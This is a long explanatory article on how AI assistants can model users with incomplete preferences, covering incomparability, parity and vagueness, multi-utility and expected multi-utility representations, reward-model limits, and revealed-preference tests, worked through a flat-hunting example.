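# How AI assistants can learn from and act for users with incomplete preferences

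## What incomplete preferences are, and what they are not

An AI assistant that searches, recommends or books for someone needs a model of what that person prefers. Economists and machine learning researchers usually assume that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Economists call this assumption completeness. Someone has *incomplete preferences* when, for at least one pair of options, she neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory, themselves disputed completeness, and that Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that forcing a decision on someone who cannot choose violates that person's rationality.

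Suppose a user is looking for a flat. She gives each one two scores out of ten, one for how well it suits her working life (the commute, a quiet room) and one for how well it suits her home life (space, friends nearby). Flat A gets 8 for working life and 3 for home life, and flat B gets 4 and 7. When the assistant asks which she prefers, she has no answer. Then the landlord of A offers a better desk and a larger balcony, which raises the flat's scores to 8.4 and 3.4. She prefers this improved version, A+, to A, but she still cannot rank A+ against B.

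Three more flats fill out her list, and to keep the example easy to check she follows a strict rule: she prefers one flat to another only if it scores at least as high on both counts and higher on one. (A real user would surely accept some trades, say a tenth of a point of home life for three points of working life.)

| Flat | Working life | Home life | She prefers it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 8.4 | 3.4 | A, A−, C |
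| A | 8 | 3 | A−, C |
| A− | 7.6 | 2.6 | C |
| B | 4 | 7 | C |
| M | 5.5 | 4.5 | C |
| C | 3 | 2 | none |

She ranks eight of the fifteen possible pairs and leaves seven unranked. So someone with incomplete preferences can still rank many pairs of options. C is a *dominated* option, meaning that she prefers another available flat to it, so no sensible assistant would recommend it. If only A, B and C are on the market, A and B are both undominated.

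### Four answers from one relation

A single relation is enough to define the vocabulary. Write x ≽ y for "the user holds x to be at least as good as y", which is called weak preference. For any pair there are two things to ask, whether x ≽ y and whether y ≽ x, and the answers can combine in four ways:

- x ≽ y but not y ≽ x: she strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y.
- y ≽ x but not x ≽ y: she strictly prefers y.
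- Both: she is *indifferent*, written x ∼ y.
- Neither: x and y are *incomparable* for her, written x ∥ y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* derives strict preference and indifference in this way. Completeness requires that x ≽ y or y ≽ x for every pair, which rules out "neither". Transitivity is a separate requirement that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. The flat-hunter's preferences violate completeness but satisfy transitivity, and theorists usually study this combination as "incomplete preferences".

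Unlike indifference, incomparability is not transitive. If a user is indifferent between flat A and a twin flat one floor up, and between the twin and a third flat, she is also indifferent between A and the third. But she can prefer flat A+ to A while being unable to rank either against flat B. An assistant that treats "I can't rank these" as "these are equally good" will infer that A+ and A are equally good, and will then wrongly conclude that she contradicts herself by preferring A+.

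### The small-improvement argument

A single question does not separate indifference from incomparability, since in both cases the user declines to prefer either flat. Adding a small improvement to one of them does. The philosopher Ruth Chang named the reasoning the small-improvement argument. Adapted to the flats, the version in Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) goes like this:

1. The user prefers neither A nor B to the other.
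2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. Therefore she does not hold A and B equally good.
5. Therefore she neither prefers A, nor prefers B, nor is indifferent.

Step 4 is the crucial step. If she considered A and B equally good, B could replace A in any comparison. Since she prefers A+ to A, she would then have to prefer A+ to B, which contradicts step 3. When someone is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one makes them prefer it, but when the options are incomparable, they may still have no preference after the improvement.

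Chang's argument is about which option is better, but there are older versions about which option a person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of the argument in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a full version published in 1958 by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa extended it in 1974 by considering two options, neither of which you prefer, and adding something of a different kind, such as justice, to one of them. He observed that you may still prefer neither, which would mean you were never indifferent between them. Joseph Raz's 1986 example is probably the best known. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

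The improvement must be large enough for the user to notice. If a better desk is too small a change, more can be added until the user notices. The improvement must also make the option better in the respect being compared. For example, a landlord who offers a free beach holiday has not improved the flat as a place to live. Chang insists on fixing this respect, the "covering consideration", in advance, because otherwise the three premises may be about different things.

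### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Some people deny that such cases show a gap in the ranking, and argue that the user has a complete ranking but doesn't know it. This is often true. People discover on a second visit that they preferred B all along, and an assistant that took every "I can't say" as final would serve them badly. Chang answers with a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judge that neither tastes better to you right now. Whipped cream improves the pie, and still neither tastes better. You are the authority on how something tastes to you at this moment, within a margin of error, and you can add cream until the improvement exceeds that margin. Chang's reply is strong for desserts but weaker for flats, because how much someone will enjoy living in a place is a forecast, and people have no special authority over forecasts.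 Chang also argues that a person can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better, which helps somewhat, but the stakes are still high.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), John Broome attributes the trouble to vagueness in "better than". Like "redder than" or "bald", the term has borderline cases, which equally acceptable ways of making it precise (sharpenings) settle differently. A claim is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. For the flats, suppose "better flat for me" can acceptably be read as putting any weight between 0.3 and 0.7 on working life and the rest on home life. A is better at weights above 0.5 and B is better at weights below it, so it is indeterminate which is better. On the incompleteness view, "A is at least as good as B" and the reverse are both false, whereas on the vagueness view neither is definitely true or definitely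 false.

Vagueness is best at capturing differences of degree. A+ beats B at every weight above 0.45, which is five-eighths of the acceptable range, while A beats B on half of the range and A− on three-eighths. Improving A therefore increases the share of weights at which it beats B, even though it doesn't settle which option is better. Calling all three pairs "incomparable" loses that information. Broome counts this against the view that some gaps in value are not vagueness, though he admits that the evidence is inconclusive.

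Broome also accepts a counterexample to his older argument, the "collapsing principle", though he thinks it contrived. The principle says that if x is definitely not better than y, but y is *not* definitely not better than x, then y is definitely better. The counterexample comes from Luke Elson, who likes to take his holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about their size. France is borderline large and Ireland definitely isn't, so the principle implies that France is definitely the better destination. But that would be true only if France were definitely large. Elson defends the vagueness view without the principle.

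Chang's own answer is *parity*. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good, which makes parity a fourth relation alongside "better", "worse" and "equal". Her chaining argument for parity compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. A small change in one respect surely can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone up the line, including Michelangelo.

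The flats illustrate a possible objection to Chang's premise. If A's working-life score is lowered by tenths until A reaches (4, 3), B matches it on work and beats it at home, so the user prefers B. But at (4.1, 3), her strict rule gives no preference. A tenth of a point is therefore enough to remove the preference, contrary to Chang's premise. This may only show that the rule is too strict for a real person, but the premise also resembles the reasoning that one more grain of sugar never makes a cup of coffee sweet. Boot (2009) rejects Chang's argument and, like Raz, treats the options in such cases as simply incomparable.

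Parity correctly describes a user who cannot rank A and B even though she has compared them thoroughly and can say where each is better. She may also resent a coin toss, and Chang objects to indeterminacy accounts because they would make an arbitrary pick always reasonable and leave nothing hard about the choice. "Incomparable" here means only that the user neither ranks two options nor holds them equally good, so it covers cases that Chang would call parity. The dispute between parity and Raz's incomparability makes little difference to an assistant, because there is no hidden ranking to find on either view. It matters much more whether the user is merely ignorant.

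### Unranked for now, or unranked for good

The economist Amartya Sen drew a distinction that an assistant can act on. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he called incompleteness *tentative* when it comes from limited information and *assertive* when it comes from an unresolved conflict of values. In a later lecture, *Reason and Justice* (2016), he distinguished provisional from settled incompleteness. His example is a man who can stop terrorists either from destroying the ancient, uninhabited city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. The man may consider every relevant reason and still be unable to rank the two. His incomplete ranking is then the result of his reasoning, and more reasoning would not help.

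Suppose the 4 for B's working life is a guess, because the user has never tried the journey to her office. If the true score were 8, B would match A on work and beat it on home life, and she would prefer B. This is tentative incompleteness, and the assistant should look up the trains or book a trial run. Now suppose she has done the journey for a month and 4 is right. She knows everything relevant about both flats and still has no view on how many evenings with friends make up for a long commute. More facts won't help her decide, and asking again will at best get an arbitrary pick. A useful assistant would explain the trade-off, keep both flats available and leave the decision to her. An assistant that confuses the two cases could keep researching when no fact would help, or let a lease be signed without a fact it could have found in a minute.

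The line between missing information and conflicting values isn't always this clean. Some information can't be obtained (nobody knows what the street will be like in ten years), and Sen allows that this too can leave a lasting gap in a ranking. People can also resolve some conflicts of value by thinking them through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incompleteness that can resolve in exactly one way from incompleteness that could resolve in several, with nothing determining the outcome beforehand. In the second case, an assistant that keeps asking may help create the ranking it then records.

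The small-improvement test also does not distinguish tentative from assertive incompleteness, because a user who is waiting for the train times will also stay undecided when one option gets a better desk. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people choosing among headsets could pay a small fee for *choice deferral*, that is, for choosing nothing for now. In one version, they could try the headsets on before the final choice. Costa-Gomes and colleagues expected people with tentatively incomplete preferences to pay for this extra information, but they acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify such preferences either.

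Sometimes a decision can't be postponed. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks. In Sen's version, it couldn't work out which haystack was better, and it should have eaten either one.

### What an assistant learns from, and four lookalikes

Assistants built on language models mostly learn what people want from comparisons. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the usual procedure: the model produces two answers to a request, a person picks one, and many such picks train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them. The developers then adjust the language model towards outputs that score well. The link between picks and scores is most often the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of picking x over y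 depends only on the difference between two single scores, s(x) and s(y):

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

A gap of one point means that people pick the better option about 73% of the time, and a gap of zero means an even split. The person usually faces a *forced choice*, with no way to answer "equal", "cannot say" or "later". Drago and colleagues report that when people do signal that they cannot choose, the common practice is to attribute this to irrationality and discard the comparison. The formula cannot represent an unranked pair, so an incomparable pair is easy to mistake for one of several things that can happen even when everyone has a complete ranking.

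Missing data is the simplest case to distinguish from incomplete preferences. Suppose the user has told the assistant that she prefers A to C and B to C, and it has never asked about A and B. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) work on gaps like this using sales records from an online wine retailer. They call the rankings incomplete, meaning that they observe only some of each customer's comparisons. Their model fills in the others from the wines' attributes and from customers with similar tastes. If a user has a complete ranking, the filled-in answer is either right or wrong, and asking the user would settle which. The flat-hunter's ranking is itself incomplete, so "A over B" and "B over A" are both wrong.

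The assistant's uncertainty about a user's preferences is different from incompleteness in the preferences themselves. After a dozen answers, the assistant may put a 60% chance on her preferring A to B, even if she has known for weeks that she wants A. In one example, Benavoli and colleagues give the assistant a probability distribution over possible utility functions for a person with a single hidden one, and the distribution tightens as the number of comparisons goes from 8 to 30. In another, the person has two hidden utilities that conflict, and the assistant learns both from 100 choices. It becomes more confident about each while the conflict between them remains, so an assistant can be quite sure that a user has no ranking.

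Incomplete preferences also differ from random error. A user who prefers A to A− may tap A− by mistake, or guess because the two look so alike, but if asked ten times she would choose A in most of them. Benavoli and colleagues also model a person who may decline to choose whenever two scores are too close to tell apart. This looks like incomparability, but the person still judges each option by a single score, and a large enough improvement to either option always ends the hesitation. The flat-hunter, by contrast, still cannot rank A against B even if A's working-life score rises to 10. Incomparability can also look like error. Someone who must choose between incomparable flats may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then appear less than fully rational to the assistant. Costa-Gomes and colleagues argue that letting people defer helps to separate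 hesitant choosers from inconsistent ones.

Disagreement is the hardest to spot, because the recorded preferences can be identical to those of one person with incomplete preferences. Suppose two partners share one account. He ranks A above B, she ranks B above A, and both are certain. If the assistant records only what they agree on, it will record the same preferences as for the single user, with A+ above A, everything else above C, and no ranking of A and B. Sen describes shared partial rankings of this kind in debates about justice, where people can agree to abolish slavery without agreeing on the ideal society. Unlike the single user, the partners can bargain, take turns or compromise on rent, and the assistant first needs to find out which of them is typing.

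## Representing the user by a set of utility functions

The record that two partners leave on a shared account suggests a way to write down the single flat-hunter's preferences too. Take two functions, w for a flat's working-life score and h for its home-life score, and let x ≽ y hold exactly when w(x) ≥ w(y) and h(x) ≥ h(y). That is her strict rule in symbols, and it makes {w, h} a *multi-utility representation* of her preferences: a set U of utility functions such that

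x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number. The user strictly prefers x to y when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y and at least one gives x a higher number. If every function gives x and y the same number, she is indifferent between them. If one function gives x the higher number and another gives y the higher number, she cannot rank them. Her list of six flats has 15 pairs, and the functions w and h agree on the order of the eight pairs she ranks. They put the other seven, which all include flat B or flat M, in opposite orders.

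A user who follows a two-score rule unsurprisingly fits two utility functions, but much messier users also fit a set of functions.

### Yes-or-no functions are enough

Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, credit the most general result to the economists Özgür Evren and Efe Ok. Every reflexive and transitive relation has a multi-utility representation, provided that the functions may be of any kind. (Reflexive means that each option is at least as good as itself.)

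The proof uses one function u_z for each option z, which gives 1 to every option the user considers at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. Suppose x ≽ y. Any u_z that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1, because y ≽ z and therefore x ≽ z by transitivity. So no function puts x below y. Conversely, suppose no function puts x below y. Since y is at least as good as itself, u_y gives y a 1. It must then give x a 1 too, which means that x ≽ y.

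For the flats, this produces six functions. The function for A gives 1 to A+ and A, and the function for B gives 1 only to B, so A scores higher on the first and B on the second. These functions record her answers faithfully, but an assistant could not use them to predict her view of a seventh flat.

Preferences must also be transitive to be represented this way, because "at least as high a number" is transitive. This excludes someone who treats any two commutes a minute apart as equally good but prefers a 20-minute commute to a 40-minute one. Bosi and colleagues represent such preferences by letting each function score only some of the options.

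A single utility function cannot replace the set. *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (Andrikopoulos, 2020) traces the use of a single function that gives preferred options higher values to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962). For the flats, w + h is such a function. It gives A+ 11.8, A and B 11 each, A− 10.2, M 10 and C 5, which respects all eight of her preferences. Any flat that maximises it is undominated, so it is useful for finding one acceptable flat. But it also ties A with B and ranks A+ above B, although she neither considers A and B equally good nor prefers A+ to B. A reward model that gives each option a single score has the same limitation.

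### What continuity and finiteness add

Continuous utility functions are useful to an assistant because what it learns about a 29-minute commute helps with a 30-minute one. But they cannot represent all preferences. Suppose the user considers any flat with a commute under 30 minutes at least as good as B, but not the same flat with a commute of exactly 30. A continuous function that ranks the flat at least as high as B at 29, 29.9, 29.99 minutes and so on must also do so at 30, so no set of continuous functions, however large, can represent her preferences.

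Preferences without such breaks can usually be represented by a set of utility functions. *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) calls the requirements "surprisingly weak", except when the set must be finite. The earlier *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) represents preferences by a vector-valued utility, a list of numbers for each option like A's (8, 3), and obtains continuous versions for preferences that are "not too incomplete".

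Functions in a finite set can miss some of the user's preferences. For example, w gives the same number to a flat at (8, 3) and one at (8, 7), although the user prefers the second. Weighted averages of w and h, with both weights positive, avoid this because they rise strictly whenever she prefers one flat to another. But any finite collection of them has a largest weight on working life, say 0.99, and then every function in it gives a higher number to a flat that loses a hundredth of a point of working life and gains a full point of home life. The user refuses that trade, so the collection doesn't represent her preferences. Bosi and colleagues prove more generally that where options vary without gaps and each is comparable with some other, no finite set of continuous, strictly rising functions can represent incomplete preferences.

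Even with continuity, her set of undominated flats can change abruptly. Gorno and Rivello (2020) show this in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* with a shopper who has two simple utility functions and faces falling prices. In the flats version, only A and B are on the market, and B's working-life score rises from 4 to 8. A remains undominated at every score below 8, but at 8 she prefers B, and A drops out. A tiny error in an assistant's estimate of that score could therefore make it wrongly discard or keep A.

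### Adding chances: the expected multi-utility theorem

An assistant can rarely guarantee the user a particular flat. An application for flat A may succeed or leave her with flat C, so the assistant needs to know her preferences over *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery p under a utility function u, written E_p[u], is the sum of p(z) × u(z) over all outcomes z.

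With completeness, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem represents preferences over lotteries by the expected value of one function. They foresaw that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", in words that Gorno and Rivello quote, but they did not work it out. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the full result in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, gives a version for any finite or countable set of outcomes. It needs three conditions:

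- *Preorder.* The relation ≽ is reflexive and transitive.
- *Independence.* For any lotteries p, q and r, and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.
- *Continuity.* If p₁ ≽ q₁, p₂ ≽ q₂ and so on without end, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

These conditions hold exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

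The representation relies mainly on independence. Since the user prefers A+ to A, independence requires her to prefer a coin toss between A+ and C to a coin toss between A and C. The converse also holds, so if she cannot rank A and B, she also cannot rank a coin toss between A and C against a coin toss between B and C.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that the independence axiom suits chances but not blends, since few people obey it when choosing proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. Living in flats A and B on alternate weeks is a blend, which may be better or worse than living in either flat, and the theorem does not cover it.

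When there are infinitely many outcomes, the choice of continuity condition can matter. McCarthy and colleagues note that Aumann thought the condition behind the two-way result too strong for his purposes and used a weaker one. They also show that a common form of continuity, which looks only at mixtures of two lotteries at a time, is not generally enough in spaces of uncountable dimension. It is enough if there is a countable list of preferred differences such that every other preferred difference is at most finitely many times as large as one on the list. Leonetti proves that even his stronger condition fails for every uncountable set of outcomes. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok avoid the problem for suitable continuous ranges of outcomes, such as any rent between two limits, by using a notion of convergence that makes continuity more demanding. These problems do not arise with six flats.

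### Why the theorem holds

With finitely many outcomes the argument is geometry, and Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, presents it in this form. A lottery over six flats is a list of six probabilities, so one lottery can be subtracted from another. Independence implies that only the difference matters. Suppose p ≽ q, and suppose another pair has the same difference, p′ − q′ = p − q. Mixing both sides of the first preference with q′ gives

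½p + ½q′ ≽ ½q + ½q′.

Because the differences match, the left side equals ½p′ + ½q, so ½p′ + ½q ≽ ½q′ + ½q. Applying independence in reverse, we can remove the shared ½q to get p′ ≽ q′.

Let C be the set of all differences p − q for which p ≽ q, and all positive multiples of these differences. The sum of two members of C is also in C, because if p ≽ q and r ≽ s, then ½p + ½r ≽ ½q + ½r ≽ ½q + ½s, by independence twice and transitivity once. By continuity, C contains its boundary. C is therefore a closed convex cone, a wedge of directions starting at zero, and the user considers a change in any of these directions no worse than no change.

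If she judges a lottery over the flats by its expected scores for working life and home life, the difference between two lotteries can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. With working life on the horizontal axis and home life on the vertical axis, the cone is the upper-right quarter. The arrow from A to A+ is (0.4, 0.4), which lies inside the cone. A and B are incomparable because the arrow from B to A, (4, −4), and its reverse, (−4, 4), both lie outside it.

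The last step uses the standard fact that a hyperplane through zero separates a closed convex cone from any direction outside it. Let u be the vector perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing to the cone's side. Its dot product with any difference p − q is E_p[u] − E_q[u], so u is a utility function. Expected utility under u never falls along a direction in the cone, but it does fall along the direction outside. So if p is not at least as good as q, some function in the set gives p the lower expected utility, as the theorem requires. The set U can consist of every u for which expected utility never falls along a direction in the cone. For the flat-hunter, these are all the sums aw + bh, plus any constant, where a and b are not negative and w and h are the two edges of the set.

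Leonetti observes that many later theorems use the same strategy, and that the technical difficulty lies in proving that the cone is closed.

### What the theorem leaves undetermined

The same geometric argument shows that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone after adding all constant functions to each set. Multiplying a function by a positive number, adding a constant to it, or including weighted averages and limits of the functions in the set therefore leaves the represented preferences unchanged.

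Adding the average ½w + ½h to the set does not change the preferences that the set represents. If w and h both rank A+ above A, their average does too, and the preference remains. The average also creates no preference between A and B, because w and h are still in the set and rank them in opposite ways.

*Replacing* w and h with averages can change which pairs the user can rank, because that depends on the functions at the edges of the set. Let t be the weight on working life, so that A scores 3 + 5t, B scores 7 − 3t and M scores 4.5 + t. A beats M at every weight above 0.375, and B beats M at every weight below 0.625. If the set contains only the averages with t between 0.4 and 0.6, A and B now both dominate M, though they are still incomparable with each other.

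This also shows how a more realistic user differs from the strict one. Suppose she would give up a tenth of a point of home life for three points of working life. That single statement rules out every weight on working life below about 0.03, and each further trade she accepts can cut away another slice. In Nau's version of the theorem, the representing set contains every suitably normalised function that satisfies the inequalities from her basic preferences. (Real answers contain mistakes, which makes the slicing less clean.)

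### A coin toss between A and B

The user cannot rank M, at (5.5, 4.5), against A or against B. But she prefers a fair coin flip between A and B to M, because its expected scores for working life, (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6, and home life, (3 + 7) ÷ 2 = 5, are both higher than M's. She would also prefer to M any weighted coin flip that gives A a chance between 37.5% and 62.5%.

She prefers the coin toss to M even though she prefers neither A nor B to M. A is worse than M at low weights on working life, and B is worse than M at high weights, but the average of their scores is half a point above M's at every weight. So no weighted sum of w and h ever ranks M first, and an assistant that looks for good flats by trying different weights will never find M. This matters when the assistant decides which flats to show her.

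The calculation assumes that her scores measure utility for gambles as well as for flats she is sure to get, which the fifteen comparisons on her list do not establish. Suppose she also values balance, and the set gains a third function that gives each flat the lower of its two scores. A+ gets 3.4, A 3, A− 2.6, B 4, M 4.5 and C 2. All eight rankings and all seven gaps remain, so no comparison between flats she is sure to get would reveal the new function. But the coin scores 3.5 on it and M scores 4.5, so she can no longer rank the coin against M. To find out whether her set includes the third function, an assistant has to ask about a gamble, such as whether she would enter a housing ballot that might give her either A or B instead of signing for M today. She might refuse simply because she dislikes leaving her home to chance, which would violate independence.

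### Unsettled tastes and unsettled beliefs

So far the probabilities have been known and the incompleteness has come from the user's tastes. The economist Truman Bewley's model, which dates from 1986, reverses this, with a single utility function u and a set Π of probability distributions. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, set out three formulas side by side, which differ only in what the user's judgements must be unanimous about:

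- Tastes: p ≽ q exactly when E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every u in U, with one π.
- Beliefs: the same inequality for every π in Π, with one u.
- Both: the same inequality for every u in U and every π in Π.

In *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012), Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella call the two sources of incomplete preferences "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". Aumann is credited with representing indecisive tastes by a set of utility functions, though the two-way version, in which a user prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set ranks it higher, came later. Bewley is credited with representing indecisive beliefs by a set of probability distributions. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni published a representation that allows for both in 2013, but its axioms cover only finite sets of prizes, according to *Certainty Equivalent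 and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019).

Nielsen and Rigotti illustrate the difference with someone who cannot choose an insurance policy, either because she doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill or because she is unsure how much risk she can tolerate. Suppose the flat-hunter has moved in with £10,000 worth of belongings and would lose them all in a burglary. Let k be the weight she gives a pound lost to burglary relative to a pound spent on a premium. Her expected weighted loss without insurance is then k × £10,000 × the chance of a burglary. She prefers a policy only if its premium is below that figure for every combination of k and burglary risk in her set.

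| What is unsettled | Chance of burglary | k | Premiums she cannot rank against no cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 2% to 8% | 1 | £200 to £800 |
| Tastes | 4% | 1 to 1.5 | £400 to £600 |
| Both, in any combination | 2% to 8% | 1 to 1.5 | £200 to £1,200 |
| Both, linked | 2% with k = 1.5, or 8% with k = 1 | as paired | £300 to £800 |

Suppose the assistant finds reliable local figures that put the chance at 4%. In the first row, the gap closes and she buys any policy under £400. In the third row, the gap shrinks to £400–£600, but more crime statistics can't narrow it further because they don't determine how much a large loss should count for her.

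The last row describes someone who thinks of burglary either as rare and devastating or as common and bearable. Nau discusses these linked pairs of beliefs and tastes as well as the free pairing in the third row. Free pairing, Nau writes, lacks a compelling basis in axioms but arises naturally when someone assesses beliefs and tastes separately, as often happens in practice. An assistant that asked the user in the last row for her range of chances, and later for her range of attitudes, would wrongly conclude that she cannot rank a £1,000 premium against no cover, when she would turn down the cover under both of her views. Linked pairs are harder to handle mathematically, because an average of two probability-and-utility pairs is usually not such a pair, so the representing set need not be convex.

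The user's choices may not reveal whether the chance of a loss or k is unsettled. A 6% chance with k = 1 and a 4% chance with k = 1.5 both put the cost of going without cover at £600, so she would choose the same policy either way. Asking her about a gamble with a known 4% chance of losing £10,000 would help. But Nau warns that no set of choices can completely separate the two, because the value of an outcome may depend on what causes it. For example, losing £10,000 to a burglar may hurt more than losing it on a wager.

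### What an assistant can read off the functions

When the representing set has finitely many edges, an assistant can check any pair by comparing expected utilities along those edges alone. It can also infer preferences that the user never stated. If she prefers A+ to A and B to C, the assistant can add the two differences to infer that she prefers a coin flip between A+ and B to one between A and C. In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) builds the cone from preferences over riskless options rather than lotteries, and shows that for a finite list of options the cone has finitely many flat sides, so linear programming can answer such questions. General facts about the user's tastes also restrict the set. If she always prefers a lower rent, other things equal, then no function in the set can rise with the rent.

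The theorem does not support treating w and h as two inner selves, a worker and a homebody who must both agree. The six yes-or-no functions represent her ranking of the flats just as exactly, so the same reasoning would give her six selves. Even the edges may not match anything she would recognise. For the user who accepts the trade of a tenth of a point for three, one edge is a mixture of about 3% working life and 97% home life. Two partners on a shared account are two people, but the assistant knows this from information other than their preferences.

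The functions don't come with weights either, and a simple sum of their scores depends on the scales used. A and B tie at 11 on the ten-point scales, but if the assistant rescores working life out of 100, A totals 83 and B 47. Her preferences have not changed, so the original tie is no reason to call the options equal. The share of possible weights for which A beats B also depends on the scales. Over all weights from 0 to 1, that share is half with the original scales and ten-elevenths after the rescoring. If the assistant considers only weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and converts that range to the new scale, the share still rises from half to about two-thirds. Improving A to A+ raises the share on either scale, so the direction of that change is meaningful, but its size is not, and the share is not the probability that she prefers A.

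As Aryal explains, the *order dimension* of a finite ordering of options with certain outcomes is the smallest number of utility functions that can represent it. For the six flats it is two. This number need not equal the number of things the user cares about, because someone with ten concerns may order a particular list in a way that two functions can represent. It also doesn't account for preferences over lotteries, for which the user who values balance needs three functions, although two are enough for her ranking of the flats.

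A different list of six flats needs three utility functions. One flat has only quiet, one has only light and one has only a garden. The other three each lack a different one of these features and have the other two. The user considers a flat at least as good as another if it has every feature the other has, and she cannot rank two flats if each has a feature the other lacks. Because she cannot rank the quiet-only flat against the one that lacks only quiet, some function must put the quiet-only flat higher. Suppose the same function also put the light-only flat above the one that lacks only light. The flat that lacks only quiet has light, so the function must put it at least as high as the light-only flat. Likewise, it must put the flat that lacks only light at least as high as the quiet-only flat. The function would then put the quiet-only flat above itself, which is impossible. The same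 argument applies to any two of the features, so each of the three needs its own function.

For long lists of options, there is generally no shortcut for finding the smallest set of utility functions that represents the user's ordering. Checking whether two functions are enough is quick, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An assistant that fits a set of functions to a long list will therefore often not know whether fewer would have been enough.

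## Testing choices for incompleteness

Before an assistant fits a set of utility functions, it needs some evidence that a single function can't represent the user's preferences. Suppose it asks the flat-hunter to pick A or B, and she picks A. She may prefer A, or she may think the flats are equally good or be unable to rank them, and have tapped the one at the top of the screen. More forced choices of this kind can't show which explanation is right. Even if all her picks fit one ranking, she may have no preferences between the flats, because someone who finds every pair incomparable might pick anything. And she may have made mistakes if her picks fit no ranking.

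Forced choices also hide ties. In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) imagines an island with one pizzeria. Half the islanders like vegetarian and four-cheese pizza equally and prefer both to ham. The other half like ham and four-cheese equally and prefer both to vegetarian. Everyone would be happy with four-cheese, but if enough people choose their other favorite, an owner who keeps only the best-selling pizza will drop four-cheese. An assistant that pools forced choices across users can make the same mistake.

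The assistant learns more if it lets the user tick every flat she would accept, lets her put off the choice, or returns to the same pair after one flat has improved. Users need some encouragement to tick every acceptable flat, since someone who is indifferent gains nothing from a second tick. Bouacida pays people a small bonus for each option they tick and then gives them one of the ticked options at random. With the bonus, people may tick something slightly worse than the best, so the ticked set is at least as large as the true set of best options. Without the bonus, it is at most as large. If the two ticked sets match, they are the true set. A flat-finding assistant can't pay users for each tick, but it could promise to book a viewing at one of the ticked flats, chosen at random.

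### Two axioms that differ by one word

Call the options on offer a *menu*, and write c(S) for the options the user accepts from menu S. The basic test of consistency for such data is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. In the version that Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, uses, someone who accepts x and rejects y from one menu never accepts y from any menu that contains x. An equivalent statement makes it easier to compare with what follows:

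- *Weak axiom of revealed preference.* Take any y in S. If, for *some* x in c(S), there is a menu that contains x and from which she accepts y, then she accepts y from S.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, relax this condition. Their version assumes that she accepts at least one option from every menu:

- *Weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority.* Take any y in S. If, for *every* x in c(S), there is a menu that contains x and from which she accepts y, then she accepts y from S.

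Suppose the landlord of A has two identical flats and improves only one, so that A and A+ are both on the market. The user accepts A and B from {A, B}, but only A+ and B from {A, B, A+}. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Because she accepted A when B was available, and she accepts B from the larger menu, the axiom requires her to accept A from the larger menu too.

Eliaz and Ok's axiom also requires a check against A+, the other flat she accepts from S. She never accepts A when A+ is available, so the axiom allows her to reject A. She rejects nothing from {A, B}, so that menu can't cause a violation, and her answers satisfy the axiom.

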